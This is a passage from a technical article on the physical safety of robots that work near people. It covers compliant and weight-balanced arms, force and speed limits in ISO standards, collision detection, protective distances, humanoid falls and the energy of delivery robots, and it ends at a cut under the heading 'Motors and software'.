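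After the impact, the arm kept pressing on the plate. Even if the software commanded maximum torque, the motors and the weight of the arm could together press with at most 24.7 N in that pose, about a sixth of the 150 N that the industrial standard of the time allowed. A useful arm of this kind could not have a much lower limit, since lifting a 2 kg load alone takes about 20 N.

Lens and von Stryk also included the energy stored in the springs, which most assessments of soft arms had left out. While the arm pressed on the plate, its springs could hold up to 2.06 joules, about seven times the kinetic energy of the original impact. If the trapped arm came free and all that energy went into a second blow, the force could reach 453 N. They therefore conclude that the arm needs collision detection in this situation, to make the motors yield. The energy can then drain back through the gears, which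 turn easily in reverse.

The arm needs no active layer to keep its pressing force low, but it needs one to release its stored energy safely. The researchers warn that their method sets no upper limit for sharp tools or for people moving towards the arm. They say the only really safe solution for nearly outstretched poses is to avoid them.

Their claim that the impact pressure is "far below the safety limits" is also too generous. The calculated pressure, 319.5 kN/m², is about a third of the value they use for tearing skin, but it is higher than the lowest pain threshold they cite for a brief impact, 250 kN/m² at the temple. The test was also slow for this arm, which reached 6.88 m/s in another experiment. At that speed, with the same effective mass and contact stiffness, the force on a clamped body part would exceed 900 N. The low mass helps a great deal, but BioRob would still need a speed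 limit near people's heads.

### Baxter

Series elastic actuators also made force control cheaper. Gill Pratt told Machine Design that placing a spring after the gears and adding simple feedback makes for relatively cheap robots. An inexpensive gearbox is less of a problem when the spring measures the force that reaches the arm.

Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks founded after iRobot, put series elastic actuators in the arms of its two-armed robot Baxter. Baxter went on sale in 2012 for about $22,000 and was meant to work next to people without a fence. Springs make it harder to hold a part in exactly the right place, which many factory tasks require. Baxter's buyers had to accept this trade-off, which the Pisa engineers had calculated, and a factory that needs precision has good reason to choose a stiff arm and rely on sensors for safety. Rethink closed in 2018, but companies fail for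 many reasons, and its closure is not evidence that the arms were unsafe.

### Changing stiffness is a control decision

A fixed spring stays soft whatever the software does. A variable stiffness actuator lacks this advantage, because the controller has to soften the joint before the arm moves fast. Its softness is therefore partly an active layer, even though it comes from a spring. In the system that Tonietti and colleagues built, a planner calculates the stiffness from the intended speed, and two motors then adjust the springs to the right tension. If the planner uses the wrong speed or a motor sticks, the arm may move fast while it is still stiff.

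The robot also needs this layer constantly, since an arm that makes one fast movement every ten seconds has to soften its joints 360 times an hour. A joint that fails to soften harms someone only if the arm hits them during a fast movement. But a stiff joint feels normal until then, so the fault could go unnoticed unless the controller checks the joint's actual stiffness. To claim inherent safety, engineers have to show that the arm would do little harm even under the software's worst command, which would be to move at full speed with the joint at its stiffest.

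Energy stored in opposing springs or muscles is another hazard. If one of the air muscles in the Stanford arm fails, the opposing muscle pulls with nothing to balance it, and the joint can jerk. Shin and colleagues expected a padded skin to contain the burst and planned to add a brake to every joint. The skin protects passively, but the brake would have to engage in time.

Lens and von Stryk mention joints that give way mechanically in a collision, so the arm can be stiff in normal work without a controller having to soften it. In a hard blow to the head, though, the force may peak before much of it reaches the joint. A breakaway part close to the tool, like the flange on the 54 kg robot in the DLR tests, acts sooner because the force reaches it first, but someone has to reattach the tool afterwards.

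## Limits on motor power, force and weight

The BioRob arm's motors are too weak to press hard, whatever the software commands. Most arms need stronger motors than their loads alone require, because the motors also have to hold up the arm's own weight. A motor that can hold an arm out horizontally can also drive it downwards, with gravity adding to the force.

*Intrinsically Safe Robot Arm* (Vermeulen and Wisse, 2010) quantifies this problem for an arm intended not even to cause pain if its control system fails completely. It treats the arm, hand and load as a 2 kg mass at the end of a 0.8-metre lever, which takes about 16 newton-metres to hold out horizontally. If the motor pushes down with that torque instead, it and gravity together supply 32 newton-metres, so the arm presses with more than 50 N, the paper's limit, at any point within 64 cm of the shoulder. If the motor drives the arm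 down from upright through half a turn, the hand reaches 9 m/s.

### Springs and counterweights

The Delft engineers solved this by letting springs carry the weight, as in a desk lamp. Suppose a lever of length l holds a mass m at its end. A spring of stiffness k runs from a point on the lever, at distance r from the joint, to a fixed point at height a directly above the joint. At an angle θ from upright, the total energy of the mass and spring is

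E = mgl cos θ + ½k(a² + r²) − akr cos θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If akr equals mgl, the two terms containing θ cancel, and the energy is the same at every angle. The arm then stays wherever someone puts it, and the motor only has to accelerate it and overcome friction. The formula requires a spring that would shrink to zero length without a load. No such spring was available, so the engineers imitated one with cables and pulleys.

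Counterweights can do the same job but add inertia, so the Delft engineers preferred springs. Researchers at Université Laval mounted their counterweights on a separate bench, and one of them moves to offset loads of up to 10 kg. The researchers there prefer weak motors to added sensors because a robot with weak enough motors physically cannot hurt anyone. Whitney points out in *A Passively Safe and Gravity Counterbalanced Anthropomorphic Robot Arm* that holding up an unbalanced arm may take all the torque a safe motor can supply, so the arm can only move slowly.

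Because the arm is balanced, Vermeulen and Wisse could use 4.5-watt motors at the shoulder, which is less power than many phone chargers supply. With a total reduction of 380:1, the motors turn the joint at no more than about one radian per second. A spinning electric motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, and this limits its speed. On a fixed supply, software can't push the motor much beyond that limit.

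The 50 N limit is based on measurements of pain. The lowest threshold found for steady pressure was 150 kilopascals, at the temple. The limit allows 100 kilopascals over a contact area of 5 cm², which gives 50 N. For a brief blow, the limit is 250 kilopascals, or 125 N. The two-mass collision model converts this into a speed. With a soft rubber cover, an effective mass of 2 kg may hit a 3.5 kg head at up to 1.57 m/s.

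The finished arm moved a 2 kg test mass 0.8 metres in 1.3 seconds when swinging sideways and in about 1.5 seconds when lifting, fast enough for the intended fruit and vegetable handling. Reaching straight out took 2.1 seconds, which was too slow, though the designers expected better control to fix this. In 22 collisions with a substitute head through a centimetre of foam, the highest force was 116 N. When softer foams were used, they flattened completely and the head took the full impact, so the result depends on the padding, which is a passive safeguard.

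These tests do not quite show that the arm could never cause pain. The engineers drove only one joint, at up to 0.94 m/s, but the calculated worst case, with several joints moving together, was 1.65 m/s. If force is proportional to speed, 116 N would become about 200 N at 1.65 m/s. The arm can also exceed 50 N within 22 cm of the shoulder and 10 cm of the elbow, where the motors have more leverage, so the designers proposed covering both joints with spheres.

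They also left the nearly straight arm for later work. With the measured elbow torque of 2.7 newton-metres and links of 0.4 metres, the formula for a straightening arm gives about 77 N at 10 degrees from straight. Another unresolved problem is the motor that adjusts the springs to the load, which they did not include in the safety calculation. If the arm dropped a 1.2 kg load while the springs were still set for it, the springs would push the hand upwards with about 12 N.

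### Slip clutches

A slip clutch can cap the torque of a stronger motor. Springs press two friction surfaces together with a force N, and the surfaces can transmit a torque of up to about μNr before they slide, where μ is the coefficient of friction and r is their average radius. If a clutch slips at 10 newton-metres, the arm can push with up to 20 newtons at 50 cm from the joint and up to 100 newtons at 10 cm.

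The clutch also limits the torque a fast-spinning rotor can add to a collision. It does not reduce the momentum of the links beyond it. Wear, oil or heat can change the torque at which it slips. Some clutches let a controller adjust that torque, in which case the physical limit is the highest setting.

Clutches work best on balanced arms. On the unbalanced arm in the Delft example, a clutch would have to hold 16 newton-metres just to keep the arm up, and gravity could add another 16 as the arm moved down.

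### Strong motors that limit their own force

Most robots sold for work beside people use another method, which the standards call power and force limiting. Their motors could press much harder than is safe, so a controller estimates the contact force, usually from torque sensors or motor current, and stops the arm if the force is too high.

DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, lists torque sensors, force sensors and speed limits among the protective measures for such robots, and lists padding and rounded shapes separately as passive measures. It warns that the term "lightweight robot" does not in itself imply any safety characteristics. If a robot's controls lack adequate safety functions, the buyer has to retrofit them or choose another robot.

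In the introduction to ISO/TS 15066, the shared-workspace specification, as reproduced by Certifico, ISO gives "major importance" to the integrity of the safety-related control system, particularly when it controls speed and force. Such a limit is therefore an active layer, and the arm can exceed it if the layer fails.

Manufacturers have good reason to choose this method, because it lets a factory run the arm slowly near people and quickly behind a fence, and change the force limit for each task. An arm whose motors cannot exceed 50 N at the hand has the same limit in every setting, and without balancing it cannot lift more than about 5 kg, including its own weight.

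### From one limit to many

Haddadin and colleagues found ISO's 2006 limits (0.25 m/s, 80 watts or 150 N) both too restrictive and "too undifferentiated". Because a robot had to meet only one of them, the limits could also be too loose. A robot delivering 80 watts while moving at one centimetre per second could push with 8,000 N, because force is power divided by speed.

ISO/TS 15066 replaced the single figures with limits for each region of the body. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, these limits began as recommendations from the German accident insurers' research institute. Robotiq, which sells robot grippers, credits the University of Mainz with the table of forces and pressures. For the chest, the specification allows 140 N of sustained force, and twice that in a brief blow if the person can move away.

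To turn a permitted force F into a speed, it rearranges the two-mass formula:

v = F / √(μk), where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Here k is the stiffness of the body region, m_H is its mass and μ is the combined mass. The specification takes the robot's effective mass, m_R, as the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts.

An arm with 20 kg of moving parts carrying a 5 kg load has an m_R of 15 kg. The specification models the chest as 40 kg with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, which makes μ about 10.9 kg. For a brief force of 280 N, the permitted speed is 280/522, or 0.54 m/s. With an empty gripper it rises to 0.63 m/s. A free hand, which the specification models as 0.6 kg with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, has the same force limit, but the loaded arm could strike it at about 1.35 m/s without exceeding that limit. The chest therefore determines the permitted speed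 wherever the arm could reach it. A sharp edge would lower the speed further, because the specification limits pressure as well as force.

The formula uses the relative speed of the robot and the person. Someone who walks into the arm at 0.54 m/s reaches the permitted speed even if the arm is stationary. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* raises the extreme case of a person running into a stationary robot, where it is not obvious what the robot could do to remain safe.

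### Class I robots

In 2025 ISO moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. ISO (2025) also dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the part about the robot itself, because whether people can safely work alongside a robot depends on the whole application, including the tool and the task. The new edition divides robots into two classes. Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the Class I limits as a total manipulator mass of 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a maximum speed of 250 mm/s. IDEC confirms the three criteria but gives no figures. Unlike in 2006, a Class I robot has to meet all three.

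A 10 kg robot moving at 250 mm/s has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, close to what the Create 3 has when it bumps into an ankle. The Delft arm, by contrast, would probably belong in Class II. TU Delft's *Statically balanced arms* gives its total mass as 10 kg, and most of the arm stays below 50 N, but its hand moves at almost four times the speed limit.

Class I robots still need safety functions, but these can be less reliable. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the usual requirement as performance level b, on a scale from a to e, which allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. For other robots, the default for a protective stop or the reduced-speed function is level d, which allows at most one per million hours. This reduced speed is again capped at 250 mm/s, so a strong robot can move as slowly as a Class I robot, but a monitored safety function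 has to keep it within that limit.

The concession matters because the standard has become more demanding elsewhere. The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. A lower reliability requirement makes sense if the hardware keeps the robot weak, since a failure would then do little harm, but it makes much less sense if ordinary software limits the speed or force. ISO's edition includes a test to measure the maximum force of Class I robots, and buyers should check whether the motors could exceed the measured value with different settings.

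The new edition became a harmonised standard in the European Union on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. But it is written for workplaces with trained adults and no public access. iTeh Standards' *ISO 10218-1* (2025) excludes consumer products, including home robots.

### NEO, a humanoid for the home

One such robot is 1X's humanoid NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month. In July 2026, Chip.pl expected it to reach American homes towards the end of the year (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). 1X advertises it as soft and gentle. The figures in 1X's *NEO* are the company's own claims, and they describe several kinds of protection.

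| 1X's claim | Kind of protection |
|---|---|
| Weight of 66 pounds (30 kg) | Physical limit on mass |
| Low-inertia tendon drive | Physical limit on the motors' share of effective mass |
| Soft lattice body and covered joints | Passive safeguard |
| HIC below 250 | A result, with no stated speed or test conditions |
| Lifts 154 pounds (70 kg) and holds 18 pounds (8 kg) with an arm | Evidence of strength, not a safety limit |
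| Walks at 1.4 m/s and runs at up to 6.2 m/s | Walking speed is probably a software limit |

The low weight and the tendon drive improve safety regardless of what the software does. *Motor Physics* (2024), a blog post by a 1X employee, explains that the company chose motors with low gear ratios so that the rotors would add little energy to a collision.

Low gearing also removes a limit that the Delft engineers relied on. Their heavily geared motors could not turn the joints quickly, whereas 1X uses strong motors with little gearing. 1X states a top hand speed of 8 m/s, which is 32 times the limit for Class I. The Robot Report quotes the company as claiming "the highest-torque density motors on earth". 1X's approach makes the moving parts light but relies largely on the controller to limit speed and force.

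SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* credits the tendons with limiting the force NEO can accidentally exert. But the tendons help NEO lift 70 kg, which takes about 690 N, so they can transmit a lot of force. NEO probably lifts that weight with both arms hanging down and its legs doing much of the work. Even the lower figure for one arm, though, implies at least 80 N at the hand, more than Class I allows.

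1X says its low-friction drive lets it calculate joint torque from motor torque, without expensive torque sensors. This helps control force, but only while the measurement and the controller work. The hands also rely on active control. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) lists tactile sensing and force control among their features.

The two published speeds differ by a factor of 4.4, so the kinetic energy differs by a factor of almost 20. At 30 kg, NEO has about 29 joules when walking and 577 when running. Merritt (2026) describes it in Fortune as moving slowly, and it may well do so in a home. However, the same legs and motors produce both speeds, so the hardware does not limit it to 1.4 m/s. 1X does not say on its product page what limits its speed in use, or whether an independent monitor checks it. The top speed has also risen since an earlier version, for which heise online's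 *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use* gave 12 km/h (3.3 m/s), again according to 1X.

The HIC figure is hard to interpret without the impact speed. In the two-mass model, the index grows as v^2.5, so going from a walk at 1.4 m/s to a run at 6.2 m/s multiplies it by about 41. If 1X measured 250 while NEO was running, the value at walking pace would be about 6. If it measured 250 at walking pace, the value for a run would exceed 10,000, far beyond the range of serious head injury. The largest industrial robot in the DLR tests also stayed below 250, at 3.7 m/s, so a low HIC does not by itself show that a robot is safe for a home.

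ISO's industrial limits do not apply to NEO, but they give a sense of scale. If a rigid 30 kg block walked into a person's chest at 1.4 m/s, the formula gives a force of about 920 N, more than three times the 280 N limit. Staying within the limit would require padding that could compress by about 11 cm. A jointed robot is not a rigid block, so the true force should be lower. A 70 kg person walking at the same speed would exceed the limit by even more, and people survive bumping into each other, but they also get out of each other's way, which is an active layer. A 30 kg robot can also fall on someone.

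The worst command is a practical concern because NEO can be controlled remotely. 1X employees can operate it through its cameras when it has not learned a chore, and Chip.pl expects hackers to try to take it over. An intruder who gained control of the motors might be able to remove NEO's speed and force limits, but could not make it heavier or its padding harder.

No independent laboratory appears to have published collision tests of NEO. The Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot at 1X's headquarters, but SlashGear's account of the visit is about chores, all of which a human operator performed remotely. 1X could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing a force-plate test like the one Lens and von Stryk ran on BioRob. The test would have to include NEO's highest hand speed and the hardest push its motors can produce.

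## Robots that detect people or contact and stop

A robot with strong motors can still work near people if it stops in time. It can measure how far away they are and stop before they reach it, or it can detect that it has touched someone and react. Both are active protective layers, and both depend on how quickly the robot detects the danger and slows down.

### Keeping a protective distance

Speed and separation monitoring systems stop a robot before anyone can reach it. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), factories usually surround the robot with a light curtain, which stops it when someone crosses the beams. A system that tracks people continuously can also let the robot start again once they have moved far enough away.

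ISO/TS 15066 adds up six distances to find the smallest permissible gap between a robot and a person. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the formula:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes, v_h(T_r + T_s). If the system does not measure the person's speed v_h, it assumes 1.6 m/s.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, v_r T_r.
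- S_s is how far it moves while braking. If it slows down evenly, this is v_r T_s/2.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far part of a body can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1.5 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to brake. The person covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds. The robot covers 0.15 m before braking and 0.225 m while braking. The total is 1.015 m, before any allowance for intrusion or measurement error.

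Almost two-thirds of that distance comes from the person's movement, so a delay adds a lot of distance even if the robot is slow. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 31 cm. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) therefore counts the time needed to detect the worker separately from the time needed to trigger the stop, because its sensor data may have to travel to a remote computer first.

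The robot does not have to choose between full speed and a standstill. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the current distance S to set the highest speed at which the robot could still stop in time. If the robot brakes with a constant deceleration a, solving the formula for its speed gives

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h

The robot in the example brakes at 5 m/s². With C left out, it could move at 2.7 m/s when the person is two metres away and 0.7 m/s at half a metre. It would have to be stationary at 16 cm, the distance the person walks during the robot's reaction time.

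Published distances vary with their assumptions. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 80 cm for a small arm, the UR3, moving at 0.5 m/s and stopping in 0.4 seconds. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey, calculates only 23.6 cm for the larger UR10e at 5 m/s, before adding the sensor's intrusion distance and its error in locating the person. That calculation assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and 5 cm. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm, which would raise the total to about 44 cm. The assumed reaction time of 4 milliseconds is also only two cycles of the robot's control loop, which leaves no time for a camera to find the person.

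Some research systems calculate everywhere the robot and the person could reach before the robot stops. *A General Safety Framework* reports that these systems can let a robot keep working with someone about 20 cm away, as long as they can measure the person's position continuously.

These distances are sufficient only if the person behaves as assumed. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover an extra 56 cm in the first example. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, consider it basically impossible to guarantee that no collision will happen, because people can move about ten times as fast as a typical robot with high gearing. The formula also cannot protect someone the sensors have missed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system in which neural networks locate people and the robot adjusts its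 speed accordingly. If the networks overlook a person behind a shelf, the system has no distance to put into the formula, and the layer fails on demand.

### Detecting contact from joint torque

A pressure-sensitive skin can detect contact, but many robot arms use only the sensors in their joints. *Robot Collisions* describes the momentum observer, a method that its authors helped develop and that commercial arms from KUKA, Franka Emika and ABB have used.

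The controller knows how much torque the motors apply, and it has a model of the arm's mass and shape. From these it predicts how the arm's momentum should change. If the actual momentum differs from the prediction, something outside the robot is probably pushing on it. For a single joint, the observer calculates

r = K[p(t) − p(0) − ∫(τ_m − β + r) dt]

where p is the momentum (inertia times speed), τ_m the motor torque, β the torque that gravity and the motion of the other joints take up, and K a gain that the engineers choose. If the model is accurate and the controller compensates for friction, r obeys

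dr/dt = K(τ_ext − r)

so it follows the external torque τ_ext with a short delay. With K at 100 per second, r covers about 63% of the difference in 10 milliseconds.

The momentum observer needs the arm's speed but not its acceleration, which is useful because most arms measure only position, and calculating acceleration from position amplifies the noise. It can reliably detect a brief knock when the arm is standing still, whereas a method that monitors the arm's energy cannot. It also indicates which part of the arm someone has touched, because a push on the forearm produces no torque in the wrist joints beyond it.

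In practice r is never exactly zero, because the sensors are noisy, the model is slightly wrong, and friction changes with temperature and load. Engineers run the robot through its normal movements with nothing touching it, record the largest r, and set the threshold a little above that. If the threshold is too low, the robot stops when there has been no contact, and if it is too high, the robot misses light contacts and detects soft ones late.

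Suppose the threshold is 2 newton-metres and K is 100 per second. The robot detects a steady contact torque of 10 newton-metres after about 2 milliseconds, and one of 2.2 newton-metres after about 24 milliseconds. It never detects a torque of 1.9 newton-metres, however long the contact lasts. A lower K filters out more noise, which permits a lower threshold, but it slows detection.

Engineers can also filter out slow changes in r, because errors in the model usually change more slowly than the force of a collision. This makes the robot more sensitive to a hard knock but less sensitive to a slow squeeze, so *Robot Collisions* suggests running a slower filter in parallel.

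A fixed threshold for detecting collisions works poorly on a legged robot, because each footstep disturbs the force estimate. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) compared a fixed threshold with one that varied with the arm's speed and the uncertainty of the force estimate. In tests with the robot standing and its arm moving, the varying threshold detected collisions an average of 14 milliseconds sooner.

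### Hard blows and slow clamping

A robot that detects a collision may still react too late to soften a hard blow to the head. When Haddadin and colleagues drove their 14 kg arm into a crash-test dummy's head at 2 m/s, the force peak lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds. They tried the arm's collision detection, and then an ideally fast version triggered by an acceleration sensor in the part that hit the head. Within a millisecond of detection, the arm could switch from following its path to only supporting its own weight. With both versions, the injury indices were the same as with no reaction.

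The motors could not stop the arm in time. Stopping its effective mass of 4 kg from 2 m/s in 6 milliseconds would have taken an average force of about 1,300 N at the hand, but the arm can produce only about 140 N, which would take 57 milliseconds to stop it. A better sensor cannot make up for this, so the DLR researchers recommend a soft covering instead.

They found the opposite in slow clamping. They simulated the arm straightening against a trapped head, with the arm's joints turning at their top speed of 120 degrees per second. Near full extension, the hand moves slowly even at that joint speed. The arm detected contact when the external torque reached 2% of the joints' maximum, and retreated to a position 5 cm short of full extension. The force stayed below the 660 N that breaks the upper jaw, even when the head was only 16 mm from the point of full extension, a distance at which the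 arm could otherwise have broken the jaw.

The outcome depends on whether the robot can detect contact and reverse before the force becomes dangerous. With the stiffness the DLR team used, a clamped upper jaw reaches its fracture force after 6.6 mm of compression. A robot hand covers that distance in about 130 milliseconds at 5 cm/s and about 3 milliseconds at 2 m/s. Reversing the motors also reduces the force in a slow squeeze because the motors produce it, whereas the force of a fast blow comes from momentum the arm already has.

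Faster detection is therefore useful when the robot moves slowly. At 25 cm/s, a 14-millisecond delay lets the hand move another 3.5 mm, which would add 350 N to the force on a clamped jaw.

A robot also has more time to stop when it hits something soft. In *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023), a robot moving at up to 0.9 m/s hit a flexible traffic cone, detected the contact within 10 milliseconds and stopped with a peak force of 80 N. The force would rise faster against a skull, which is much stiffer.

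After detecting contact, the robot still has to react safely. The simplest reaction is to stop, but an arm that stops while pinning someone to a wall keeps them pinned. It may be better for the arm to retreat, or to go slack while still holding up its own weight so that the person can push it away.

### A fast arm without a fence

The commercial argument for active sensing is that a robot can work quickly when nobody is near and slow down only when someone approaches. At the Class I limit of 0.25 m/s, a robot's hand takes 3.6 seconds to cover 90 cm. At 10 m/s it would take less than a tenth of a second, ignoring acceleration and braking time.

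Mantis Robotics (2026), an American company, claims this speed for its MR-1, an arm with a reach of 90 cm and a payload of 5 kg. Its built-in sensors continuously scan for moving objects, and the arm adjusts its speed in response. In February 2026 Mantis announced that the MR-1 had become the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems. The company says the arm has 47 safety functions and that all its safety features meet performance level d.

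In June, Mantis Robotics gave the arm's top speed as 10.6 m/s and called it "6x faster than any cobot" (collaborative robot). That seems exaggerated, since an example in *Proximity Perception* gives the UR10e, a cobot, a maximum speed of 5 m/s, about half as fast. Mantis may have meant the speeds at which cobots usually work near people.

SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of a large testing company, certified Mantis's arm to ISO 10218-1. This is a meaningful outside check, but the certification covers only the robot, not the tool or layout of a particular workplace. Nobody outside Mantis appears to have published a test of how often the arm's sensors miss a person or how quickly it stops.

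Those figures matter a great deal at 10 m/s. If the MR-1 took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to brake, like the robot in the first example, it would need a protective distance of 3.1 m. With half the reaction time and a third of the braking time, it would still need about 1.2 m. Even without a fence, the arm can therefore use its top speed only when its sensors can confirm that no one is within that distance.

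The physical hazard also remains. A 5 kg load moving at 10 m/s has 250 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 8 joules for the DLR arm's effective mass at 2 m/s. At the failure rate that performance level d allows, any one safety function could fail dangerously up to six times a year across a thousand arms that each run for 6,000 hours a year. Most of those failures would harm nobody, because someone would have to be in the arm's path before the fault was detected. But if the arm did hit someone, neither low mass nor low speed would limit the injury.

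### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

An industrial arm usually reaches its safe state by braking and cutting power to its motors, but a humanoid that loses power can fall over. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns that a falling humanoid could crush someone. Some models now weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kg).

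The energy of a fall can be estimated by treating the robot as a rigid pole of even thickness. A pole of mass m and height h that topples from upright releases mgh/2, and its top hits the floor at √(3gh). For an 80 kg robot 1.7 m tall, this is about 670 joules and 7 m/s. A 30 kg robot of the same height would hit the floor just as fast but with only 250 joules. Low mass is valuable here because a person under a fallen robot is clamped between it and the floor.

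The pole would take about 1.2 seconds to fall from a lean of five degrees. Designers can use that time to make the robot fall less dangerously. David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the company's 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself. That should protect people nearby better than a fall at full length, but if the collapse needs motors and a controller, a power failure could disable both the walking and the protection at once.

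*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an Agility Robotics humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass from 85 cm to 50 cm, a later fall releases about 40% less energy. But the robot has to kneel before the person is close enough for it to fall on them. A robot 1.7 m tall could fall on anyone within about 1.7 m, and if kneeling took one second, someone walking towards it would cover 1.6 m in that time. The robot would then need to detect the person more than three metres away, and someone who comes round a corner may already be closer.

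Contact reflexes are harder to design for a humanoid than for an arm bolted to a bench. The arm can go slack when it touches someone, but a humanoid that relaxed its legs would fall. Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin (2017) point out in *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids* that engineers have to design the reaction so that the robot stays stable throughout, and that this depends on accurate information about the contact.

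Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that stops the robot when its sensors indicate a hazard. Amit Goel, a senior director at the company, told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often, and that Nvidia's software lets them run together. The extra information may help the robot choose between stopping, kneeling and stepping aside. But the more the two share, the more faults can disable both, so buyers should ask which parts of the safety system keep working when the main computer fails.

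### The planned standard and reported incidents

ISO is writing a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. According to ZDNet Korea, ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said the industry had found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. The standard will therefore cover industrial mobile robots that can fall over when they lose power, including four-legged ones and those that balance on wheels. Because it is limited to industrial robots, it probably won't cover humanoids sold for the home, such as NEO.

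Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a draft Chinese guideline that calls for these standards by 2028, with safety among the subjects. Companies may not wait for such standards. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without cages within 18 months, which would be by April 2028 at the latest.

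Reported harm from humanoids has been minor so far. In 2026 one kicked a small child during a performance in China. Kikar's *הוול סטריט ג'ורנל*, an Israeli summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says this happened at an amusement park in Xinjiang and that, according to officials, the child was not seriously hurt. At a restaurant in California, another robot moved uncontrollably, hit a table and sent dishes and food flying towards the diners; neither incident involved a fall.

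Manufacturers told Mint they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously injured or killed anyone. They have an interest in saying so, and few people work next to these robots yet. At one car-parts factory, Agility's humanoids still work inside a Plexiglas cage.

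## Light, slow vehicles and sidewalk delivery robots

A low robot on wheels stands still when it loses power, whereas a humanoid may fall over. Sidewalk delivery robots, which carry meals and groceries over short distances, are also light and slow compared with the cars they are meant to replace. The American operator Serve Robotics calls them "inherently safer" than cars in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, because cars carry more kinetic energy. The claim is fair for collisions and specifies what the robots are safer than, as claims of inherent safety should, but it covers only the harm a robot does with its own energy.

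### Energy and stopping distance

A vehicle's stopping distance is its braking distance plus the distance it covers before the brakes act:

d = vt + v²/2a

where t is the delay and a the deceleration. Like kinetic energy, the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, but the braking distance stays the same if the brakes are strong enough, because a heavier vehicle also presses its tyres harder onto the ground.

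Streeter (2026), Serve's head of safety, writes in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* that pedestrians, bicycles and cars all slow down at roughly 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²), and that Serve designed its robots to do the same. The table below assumes this deceleration and a half-second delay for every vehicle, although a car can brake harder in an emergency.

| Vehicle | Mass | Top speed | Kinetic energy | Stopping distance |
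|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship robot, loaded | 35 kg | 6 km/h | 49 J | 1.1 m |
| Coco robot | 50 kg (assumed) | 8 km/h | 125 J | 1.6 m |
| Serve robot | 73 kg (2019 model, empty) | 18 km/h | 880 J | 4.9 m |
| Nuro R2 delivery pod, loaded | 1,150 kg | 40 km/h | 72,000 J | 18 m |
| Car | 1,500 kg | 48 km/h | 135,000 J | 25 m |

The Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot* describes a 2017 model that weighs 25 kg with its flagpole and carries up to 9.1 kg. Wevolver's *Starship Robot* gives a total of 35 kg, which probably includes the load. The Serve row combines the top speed of the current third-generation robot with the weight of the first model, so the true energy may differ.

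A car at 48 km/h (30 mph) has about 2,800 times the kinetic energy of the Starship robot. Serve's robot has 18 times the energy of Starship's, although it weighs only about twice as much, because it can go three times as fast.

### What a low speed makes possible

A robot that can stop in 1.1 metres only has to recognise obstacles a few metres ahead. The car in the table needs 25 metres, and at that distance a child appears much smaller in the camera image. The robot can also stop for anything it doesn't recognise, without first working out whether it is a dog or a plastic bag.

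When a robot stops, a person has time to help. Serve's remote supervisors watch the robots over a video link and assist at some crossings or when a robot gets stuck. During a one-second video delay, a robot at 6 km/h moves 1.7 metres, while a car at 48 km/h moves 13 metres. Serve says one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once, and that the robot overrides any command that would cause a collision. A mechanical brake stops the robot if the power or the computer fails.

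Standing still is not a safe state on a road or railway, so a delivery robot needs an active layer in addition to its brake to keep it from stopping there. In January 2026, a train destroyed a Coco robot that had stopped on a railway line in Miami, ZDNet Korea reported.

### Motors and software

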